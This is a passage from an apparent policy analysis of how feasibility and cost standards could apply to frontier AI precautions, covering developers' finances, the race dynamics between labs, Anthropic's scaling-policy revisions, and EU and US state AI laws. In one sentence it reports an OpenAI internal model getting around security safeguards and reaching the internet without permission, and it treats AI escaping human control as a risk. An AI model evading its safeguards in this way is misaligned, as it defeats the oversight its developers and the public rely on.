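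For a company like this, a regulator would need to judge whether the precaution would make investors stop funding it, which is much harder than judging whether a cotton mill can cover its costs. Investors can lose confidence for reasons unrelated to safety, and a developer could always say that its next round of funding was in doubt. The regulator could look at the developer's cash, as in the estimate of the delay, but this is an imperfect guide too, because the developer may already have promised that cash to suppliers.

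Accounting choices make profit an even less reliable test of whether a company can afford a safeguard. Without its $2.0 billion of donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter. A sensible rule would not excuse a company from a safeguard because it had matched its employees' gifts to charity. OSHA rarely faced this problem because most of the industries it regulated were old, made steady profits and spent little on growth.

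### Which activity has to survive

The three-month delay also looks larger or smaller depending on what the regulator counts as the activity. If the activity is one release, and the model will be out of date six months after it is ready, the delay takes half of the model's commercial life. If the activity is one company's business, the estimated loss was 8% of a year's revenue. If it is frontier development as a whole, the loss is also about 8%, assuming that Anthropic and OpenAI represent the industry and each loses a quarter's growth. Together they would lose about $8.7 billion of $108 billion in revenue.

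The two developers' losses from the delay would be very small compared with spending on all AI. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. The losses would be 0.6% of that.

Masur and Posner's complaint that agencies can redraw an industry's boundaries also applies to frontier AI. Driesen concedes that agencies have this discretion, but notes that a court upheld OSHA's treatment of industries in the chromium case partly because the agency had consistently set one limit for everyone. Lawmakers could get the same protection for frontier AI by defining the industry in the statute before any developer has a particular release to defend.

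Counting closures doesn't work well as a test of feasibility in an industry as small as frontier AI. Driesen describes a rule on pulp and paper mills for which the Environmental Protection Agency chose an option that would close two of 158 mills over options that would close four or nine. Driesen suggests that lawmakers who want a clearer rule could cap closures at a percentage, such as 10% of plants. If frontier AI has five leading developers, one closure is 20% of the industry. A 10% limit would then forbid any precaution that closed even one developer, so the weakest would in effect set the standard for the rest.

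If an AI developer goes bankrupt, its models and data centres still exist and another company can buy them, whereas when a mill closes for good, its cloth production and jobs are usually lost. The developer's shareholders would lose heavily, but its customers might notice little, and the new owner could take the precaution with less debt.

### The order in which costs arrive

Masur and Posner also objected that feasibility depends on the order in which rules are adopted, which economists call path dependence. A rule that an industry could easily have afforded may become infeasible once earlier rules have used up its profits.

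An expensive early rule could easily leave AI developers with little money for later precautions. Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter was 15% of revenue. If a regulator had first required every developer to keep using the 2025 version of the filters, which cost 11.5% of revenue, little would have been left for security or delay. The regulator would have used most of the industry's capacity to pay for precautions on a safeguard that later became more than twenty times cheaper. Developers could also exploit the order in which rules are imposed, by accepting expensive rules that do little and then claiming they can't afford a more important one.

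Driesen replies that cost-benefit analysis has the same weakness. Suppose a rule to stop factories from sucking in fish with their cooling water would cost $100 million. In a badly polluted river, it would save 5 million fish worth $10 each, or $50 million in total, so it would fail the test. If other rules cleaned up the river over twenty years, the same rule would then save 20 million fish, worth $200 million, and pass. Agencies can manipulate this analysis too. Driesen says the Environmental Protection Agency made a rule on mercury from power plants look less valuable by first adopting another rule that counted some of the same benefits.

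The value of one AI safeguard can depend on another. Filters, for example, prevent little harm if thieves can copy a model and run it without the filters. A cost-benefit analyst might therefore reject filters when the model's weights are poorly protected, but approve them once a rule requires better security.

Driesen is right that both methods have this problem. But the feasibility standard has an extra weakness for frontier AI, because a developer can change the result through its own decisions, for example by borrowing. A company's debts have a large effect on whether it can pay for a precaution, but little effect on the precaution's benefits, since they don't reduce the number of people a pandemic would kill.

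### Promises to spend

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and data centres. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone costs $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

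Commitments to buy computing can make an affordable precaution unaffordable. Suppose a developer has $8 billion a year left after paying its costs, so it can bear a delay that costs $5.4 billion. If it then signs a contract for another $7 billion a year of computing, it has $1 billion left, and the same delay threatens its survival. The danger from its models has not fallen and may have risen, since it will use the extra computing to build stronger ones. A rule that exempted developers because of such contracts would require the least from those scaling fastest.

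Anthropic's stated commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in its first filing to $121.3 billion in the amended one a week later. The $6.8 billion increase is more than the estimated cost of delaying a model for three months.

Developers have some choice over the terms of their computing contracts, though they could fairly say that they need computing to compete and serve customers, and that long contracts are cheaper than short ones. Tully finds that 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic's main infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable, which leaves about $189 billion that the company apparently can cancel. A developer that expected safety delays could ask for more cancellable contracts, or for the right to resell computing it doesn't need. It would probably pay more for these terms, and the extra expense would be a cost of taking precautions.

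A regulator could address the problem by ignoring commitments signed after the developer could foresee the rule. The courts reasoned similarly that a rule was not infeasible just because companies that had lagged behind on safety would close.

The cost of precautions is harder to weigh when the losses would spread beyond the developer. Suppliers may have borrowed to build data centres, relying on money that Anthropic has promised them. If a leading developer failed to pay for its computing, its suppliers might struggle to repay their own lenders, and people with no connection to AI could lose savings or jobs.

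Harm to developers' lenders is a more serious argument against expensive precautions than developers' lost profit, because it resembles the "massive dislocation" that courts told OSHA to avoid. It would justify phasing in an expensive rule or providing government help for the lenders. It is a poor reason to accept the risk of catastrophic harm indefinitely, since the argument would grow stronger with each year of further borrowing. Regulators also have a reason to announce expensive precautions early, while developers and their lenders can still plan for them.

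### Infeasible or only costly

A leading developer could not plausibly call testing, outside evaluation or the newer filters infeasible. Even if testing and the 2026 filters cost three times their estimates, together they would take less than 3% of Anthropic's revenue. The expense would add little to the losses that OpenAI's investors already accept, though OpenAI could say that it has no profit to pay from. A much smaller company might be unable to pay, but a company that can't afford to test a dangerous model has a weak case for building one. Under the American cases, its failure would not excuse the industry.

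Security against ordinary criminals and competitors is expensive but affordable. A developer might credibly claim that no method yet protects against the most capable states. A regulator would then have to rely on delay or on stopping developers from training the most dangerous models.

On these figures, the hardest case is a delay of two or three months, which is expensive enough to fail OSHA's screen. If Anthropic claimed that such a delay was infeasible, the claim would probably fail, given its cash and its growth during the months when it restricted Mythos. OpenAI's claim would be stronger, because it already loses so much. If its revenue had stayed at the second quarter's level, about $6.7 billion, its third-quarter loss might have been $14.2 billion instead of $10.9 billion. That would be painful, but if OpenAI can finance the smaller loss, it can probably finance the larger one for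 a single quarter.

Withholding one model until a safer one is ready also looks costly and survivable. But if developers could never train or release anything stronger than their current models, Anthropic might well fail as it is now financed. It would still owe about $441 billion, the non-cancellable part of its main contracts, with no new products to help pay for it. If the activity in question is frontier development, such a halt would end it by definition, whatever the developers' finances, although they could keep selling their existing models.

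All these estimates assume that a developer's rivals take the same precautions. A developer that delayed while its rivals did not might lose existing customers as well as a quarter's growth.

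## Whether competition makes precautions infeasible

Frontier developers usually argue that a precaution would ruin any company that took it alone, and seldom that it would ruin the whole industry. If only one developer delayed its next model by three months, its customers could switch to a rival, but if every developer did, customers would have nowhere better to go. Developers often add that the public would also be worse off if a careful company fell behind, because careless developers would then have the most powerful models.

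The first claim is about a company's income, while the second is about safety and would matter even to someone who didn't care whether the company survived.

### Why two developers may both skip a precaution

In an invented example, two developers each expect $10 billion in profit from their next model. A model released without a certain precaution has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each company everything it owns, worth $200 billion. Each unprotected model therefore costs each developer an expected $2 billion, whoever released it. The precaution removes this risk and costs $1 billion. If only one developer takes it, that developer loses customers worth $3 billion to the other.

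| Expected result ($ billion) | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the precaution | A 9, B 9 | A 4, B 11 |
| A skips it | A 11, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

If B takes the precaution, A does better by skipping it, with $11 billion instead of $9 billion. If B skips it, A still does better by skipping it, with $6 billion instead of $4 billion. B faces the same choice, so both skip the precaution and end up with $6 billion each, when they could have had $9 billion each if both had taken it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public has even more reason to want both companies to take the precaution, because most of the people a catastrophe would kill have no stake in either company.

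A rule that binds both developers can lead both to take the precaution. Skipping it gains a developer $2 billion whatever its rival does, so if regulators catch every violation, a fine of more than $2 billion makes complying worthwhile. If they catch only half, the fine has to exceed $4 billion. When both developers comply, the precaution costs each of them 10% of its profit, compared with 40% for a developer that takes it alone and loses customers.

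Regulators who apply the feasibility standard ask what the industry as a whole can bear. A company can't defend itself by showing that it would fall behind if it acted alone, because a rule would bind its rivals too. The competition argument is therefore a good reason to regulate those rivals rather than to exempt the company.

The example also depends on the value of the customers a careful developer would lose. If they were worth less than $1 billion, each developer would do better to take the precaution whatever the other did, because the precaution costs $1 billion and spares the developer an expected loss of $2 billion.

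For short delays, the loss may be that small. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened.

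One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had just gone public, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement. Both companies also acknowledge that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. But neither delay looks as ruinous as the argument implies.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has set out the competition argument in unusual detail in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which began with a conditional promise to pause training. The first version, published in September 2023, required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for models with more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described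 the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception for rivals, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it lowered them, it would have to make a case to the US government for regulation.

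Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the promise. The company argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do collectively. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

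The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use it or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports on the risk. A company could take all of these useful steps and still be unable to make that argument.

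Competition was only one of the reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that test results had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the planned safeguards might also be impossible for any company alone. The company cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that nobody could yet meet its highest standard for protecting model weights, an obstacle that would remain even if Anthropic had no rivals.

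The same post contains evidence against the competition argument. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, without waiting for a law or an agreement, and said it had done so "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy. Anthropic feared that higher levels would be different, and it may be right, but it was predicting costs it had not yet incurred.

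Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the promise to pause. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

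### What Anthropic now promises about its rivals

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes three situations in which the company's duties depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

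| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and to delay as needed until it can |
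| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay don't cover the situation that most worries people, a close race with at least one careless competitor, because the first doesn't apply in a close race and the second doesn't apply if any competitor is careless. That situation also seems the most likely. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). It could arise soon, since Anthropic warned investors this autumn that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

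Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. The November delay suggests it means this, because Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step to meet a higher safety standard. But Anthropic only has to consider pausing, so it could still decide against it.

If every developer adopted the second promise, each would have to hold back only once it had strong evidence that the others were safe. In the invented example, this could leave both developers at $6 billion, each waiting for the other. A conditional promise works well when companies can see each other's safeguards, but the appendix concedes that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

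Williams and Freund point out that this makes the starting point important. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals proved careless. It now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals prove careful or it gains a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, the stronger safeguards stay in place only under the old policy.

The third promise also applies to less capable models, and resembles the American pollution rules based on the best available technology. However, it compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's cost, not with what Anthropic can afford. Suppose a rival that makes its own chips runs a better filter for $200 million a year, and the same protection would cost Anthropic $400 million. Anthropic could easily afford this, since it is about 0.6% of its yearly revenue at the third quarter's rate. But because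 the rival pays half as much, Anthropic could reasonably say that the promise doesn't apply.

### Clauses in other companies' frameworks

Other large developers included exceptions that depend on rivals' conduct in the frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admit that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one, because OpenAI could drop most of its safeguards and still have stronger ones than a rival with almost none.

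Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. It warns that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. It doesn't say how careless a rival must be before Google could lower its protection, or how far Google could lower it.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model's danger depends on whether it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, a model that helps an attacker no more than a competitor's does would not meet this test, so the strictest measures would not apply. Meta might therefore never have to announce, as OpenAI would, that it was relaxing a safeguard because of a rival, since the rival's model could already keep Meta's below the threshold.

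Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the previous version of the policy let Anthropic follow a careless rival across a danger threshold, whereas the third version lets it cross first. A company that crosses first can't say that the danger already existed and can only predict that somebody else would soon have created it.

### Marginal risk

The exceptions for rivals rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Measuring this is often sensible. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a company prevents very little harm by blocking the same explanation in its own product.

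A problem arises when every developer judges its model by comparison with everyone else's. Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models and an attacker needs only one of them.

| Models available | Chance of a catastrophic attack within a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% |
| A's only | 1.0% |
| B's only | 1.0% |
| Both | 1.1% |

A can truthfully say that its model adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, given B's model, and B can say the same of its own, given A's. Yet together the two models add one percentage point, four-fifths of which appears in neither company's figure. Nearly all the danger would disappear if both companies withdrew their models, but neither has a reason to withdraw first.

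The total risk can also rise gradually. If a rule let each new release add at most 0.2 percentage points to the existing risk, ten more releases that each added 0.15 points would all comply, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Together they would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1.1% to 2.6%.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a similar case in 1975. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village still goes hungry. A developer that counts only its own small addition to the risk reasons like the bandits in the second week.

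Regulators could avoid this by measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as the harm people would do without AI, and by capping the total risk. They would then have to decide how to divide the permitted risk among developers.

The argument from marginal risk is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse. An attacker who can use A's model has little need for B's. But B's model is no less likely to escape human control just because A's might, so adding it could nearly double the risk of an escape.

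Anthropic's policy addresses part of the problem. If the company thinks the industry is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

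These rules make the reasoning visible, which is better than a private judgement. But the policy defines marginal risk relative to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and those risks are unavoidable only from Anthropic's point of view. Its competitors could avoid them, and can likewise claim that the risks from Anthropic's systems are unavoidable.

### "Someone else will do it"

Anthropic claims that it adds little risk, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. It can publish its safety methods, attract staff who care about them and push other companies to match it. Amodei says that when a few recruits turned down other companies and told them they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. If this is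 right, a careful developer that stopped developing frontier AI would lose its influence as well as its sales.

The philosopher Bernard Williams tested this kind of reasoning in 1973 with the example of George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job at a laboratory developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who cares only about results would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer missed something, because people are responsible for what they do themselves in a way that they aren't for what others do.

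George's case is in some ways easier to defend than a developer's. He knows that the other chemist wants the job, whereas a frontier developer has to predict what its rivals would do. He also plans to work slowly, while the developer competes by working fast. Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

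Every developer can also make this argument. Several may sincerely believe that they are the most careful, but at most one of them can be right. A person exposed to the risk has no reason to accept it from all of them on those grounds. On Hansson's view, that person has a right not to be endangered, and a developer doesn't answer their complaint by saying that a competitor would have endangered them anyway.

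Still, results matter a great deal when the possible harm is extinction. If Anthropic stopped and a less careful company released an equally powerful model a month later, people would be in more danger, even if Anthropic were blameless. In June 2026 the company called for developers to arrange a verifiable pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company conceded a pause by one company would be easier to arrange, but said it would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

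That may be true of a permanent stop. It is less convincing for a delay of weeks or months, because a leader that waits for less time than its lead is still ahead afterwards. A pause can also influence people who aren't competitors. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. They doubt that admitting to an unacceptable risk in a published report would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway.

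Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the third version more favourably. They thought the collective action problem was real and had never expected Anthropic to keep the promise if it became costly. If the company had kept the promise but relied on the exception for rivals, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an honest policy with more public reporting. But they thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since by its own reasoning only collective action could solve the problem. They also thought it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

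Mowshowitz agrees that withdrawing the promise openly was better than breaking it later, but gives more weight to the people who had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, recalls its employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He thinks these assurances made working there more acceptable and eased the pressure from critics. Mowshowitz expects rivals' conduct to become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever stopping would be expensive, and promises to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at significant cost.

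The November delay counts somewhat against that prediction, though six weeks is short and Anthropic kept selling its existing models. Along with the delay, the company said it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It would not have done this if it believed that any unilateral sacrifice would put it out of business.

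OpenAI has offered a different reason for not acting alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". This is a good argument against letting one company set the pace for everybody, but it isn't a reason for a company to release its own model, because every release is also a decision by one company.

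### When the rivals are abroad

A national rule can bind every developer in a country, but not their competitors abroad. The competition argument has some support in feasibility law when the competitors are foreign. In the asbestos decision that shaped the test of economic feasibility, the court said OSHA could consider whether a rule would leave an industry unable to compete with imports. If American developers had to delay every model by a year, and their customers could buy equally good Chinese ones in the meantime, the whole American industry might be in danger, not just one company.

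Governments can apply the same rule to every model sold in their country, as they do with food and cars, so that foreign developers gain no advantage there by skipping a precaution. American developers could still lose customers in other countries, but they would keep their largest market.

No trade rule solves the safety problem, because a model that a foreign company never sells in the United States could still help start a pandemic there. How much this matters depends partly on how far ahead the United States is. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A single two-month delay by all American developers would use up a sixth to a third of a lead that size.

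Repeated delays would use up more of American developers' lead over Chinese developers. If the Americans trained two generations of models a year and waited two months before each, they would lose four months a year, and their lead would be gone in 18 months to three years. This assumes Chinese developers would continue at the same speed. If they make some of their progress by copying American models, an American delay would slow them too.

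Amodei concludes that developers should slow down, but that a full pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from the same short lead but wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the lead allows. The pause is meant to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, before the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown. Lifland thinks American developers should resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

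Their disagreement is largely about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. If a few months of extra work is enough, the United States can delay without losing its lead, and its developers can't use China as an excuse. If the work takes many years, it would outlast any lead American companies have ever held, but winning the race would neither benefit the winner nor make anyone safe, because the winner couldn't control the system it had built.

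The argument for racing is stronger when the main danger is what a hostile government might do with a powerful model that works as intended. In that case, a country could be safer if it built its own model first, even at some risk of an accident. An American developer that relies on this argument is asking people in every other country to accept that risk so that the United States can stay ahead.

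An agreement between countries would work like the binding rule in the two-developer example, except that no court could fine a government that broke it. Violations would also be hard to detect. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever quietly continued while others paused could inherit the lead. In the example, a developer gained $2 billion by breaking the rule. If inspectors found only one hidden training run in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter violations. Better inspection would allow a much smaller penalty, so an international agreement on precautions depends heavily on whether each side can see what the other is training.

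## What AI laws and proposals require

If a rule binds every developer, none has to fear losing customers to a careless rival, but lawmakers still have to decide what happens when no affordable precaution makes a model safe. The approach in American workplace law would let the industry continue despite the remaining risk. None of the main AI laws in Europe and the United States takes this approach. Most let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so cost can influence the decision even if the law doesn't mention it.

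### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes serious harm to public health or safety that could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", test the model with state-of-the-art methods, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article has no exception for cost, but it doesn't specify how far a developer must reduce a risk.

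The Act is more specific about high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Providers of those systems must eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through good design, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. This test combines technological feasibility with a limit on risk, and it doesn't mention what the provider can afford.

For the most capable models, the details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

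Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as a series of capability levels, and allows a margin for uncertainty. It may "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then reassess the risks.

On paper, the Code sets a safe-level standard, under which a developer that cannot afford to bring a risk down to the acceptable level has to stop, even if stopping ruins the company. But the developer also proposes the level. One company might refuse to release a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon, while another might refuse only if the model helps experts design a new one. Each has to justify its criteria to the Commission's AI Office, but the Code sets no maximum probability of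 catastrophe for the office to check them against. A company worried about cost can therefore choose criteria it expects to meet.

The EU AI Act requires the measures in its Code of Practice to be "proportionate to the risks", so precautions depend on the danger, not the developer's budget. This is a reason to demand stronger precautions against a risk of mass death. The Act's reference to state-of-the-art testing could weaken the rules, because a developer might use the best tests available and still learn too little from them. The developer would then have met its testing duty but would still have to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

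The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A three-month delay would cost the company an estimated $5.4 billion, so a developer that cared only about money might prefer the fine. A fast-growing company would pay even less relative to its current revenue, because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover. The power to take a model off the market is therefore more important than the power to fine.

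A developer challenging a recall in court would probably argue that it was disproportionate, and the judges would then have to consider the developer's losses. European judges have not treated such losses as decisive. In 1990 the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, reasoning that the ban's aims, including protecting health, could justify even substantial losses for some businesses.

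The EU AI Act gives less protection against the risks of scaling up a model than against the risks of releasing it. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although Article 55 also refers to risks from development. It is unclear how far the European Commission could intervene against a training run, or against a model that a company uses only internally. The Code of Practice covers development, but only for companies that signed it.

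### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. The definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so it doesn't work as a numerical limit on risk.

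SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about the danger. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety. Anterola and colleagues describe SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, but the duty in SB 53 is less direct.

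A developer could apparently comply with SB 53 while skipping any safeguard that costs more than a tenth of its profit, as long as its framework allows this. No leading developer has published a rule this explicit, but several frameworks contain exceptions that apply when rivals are careless, and a developer that relies on such an exception is still following its framework. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

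SB 53 prohibits a developer from quietly dropping a promised safeguard because it has become expensive. However, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes.

Legislators in both states had earlier passed stricter bills. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's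 law, and the amendments removed the ban.

| Bill | Status | Main duty | If no affordable precaution makes a model safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care, and release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Release is illegal if the remaining risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version (New York) | Replaced | Follow a written safety plan, and release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk | Release is illegal if the remaining risk is unreasonable |
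| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish a framework and follow it | Release is legal if the framework allows it |
| RAISE Act, final version (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | Release is legal if the framework allows it |

The word "unreasonable" makes cost relevant, but courts would probably apply the negligence test, which, unlike a feasibility standard, doesn't excuse a company for being short of money. The altered industry described earlier took every precaution it could afford and still left 5,000 expected deaths, valued at $71 billion, against benefits of $55.5 billion. A court applying either of the stricter bills could well have found that risk unreasonable. But if the benefits had been worth $100 billion, the developer would have had a good defence, however many people the release put at risk. Both bills therefore came closest to a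 cost-benefit standard, while the laws that replaced them leave the weighing of costs and benefits to the developer.

### A government power to block models

Amodei's November outline for federal legislation would take the final decision away from the developer. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, government agencies or companies they license would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block any release, internal deployment or training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Developers would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

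The agency could stop a model that no affordable precaution made safe, and the developer's finances would not obviously matter. But "unacceptable" is as vague as "unreasonable", and American courts sometimes interpret vague words as requiring regulators to consider cost. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered cost before deciding that it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. A developer could argue on similar grounds that a risk is unacceptable only if it outweighs the model's benefits. To rule that argument out, Congress would have to say so, as it did clearly enough in the air quality law that the Court upheld in 2001.

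Amodei also wants to control how fast capabilities advance. In September he suggested two methods, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the outline (Parekh, 2026). One was to limit the computing power developers spend on improving capabilities, and the other was to block models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards developers for making models safer. Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model even if it posed no imminent danger.

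That is a large change from the bill Anthropic was showing lawmakers in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that under the leaked draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. Evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model.

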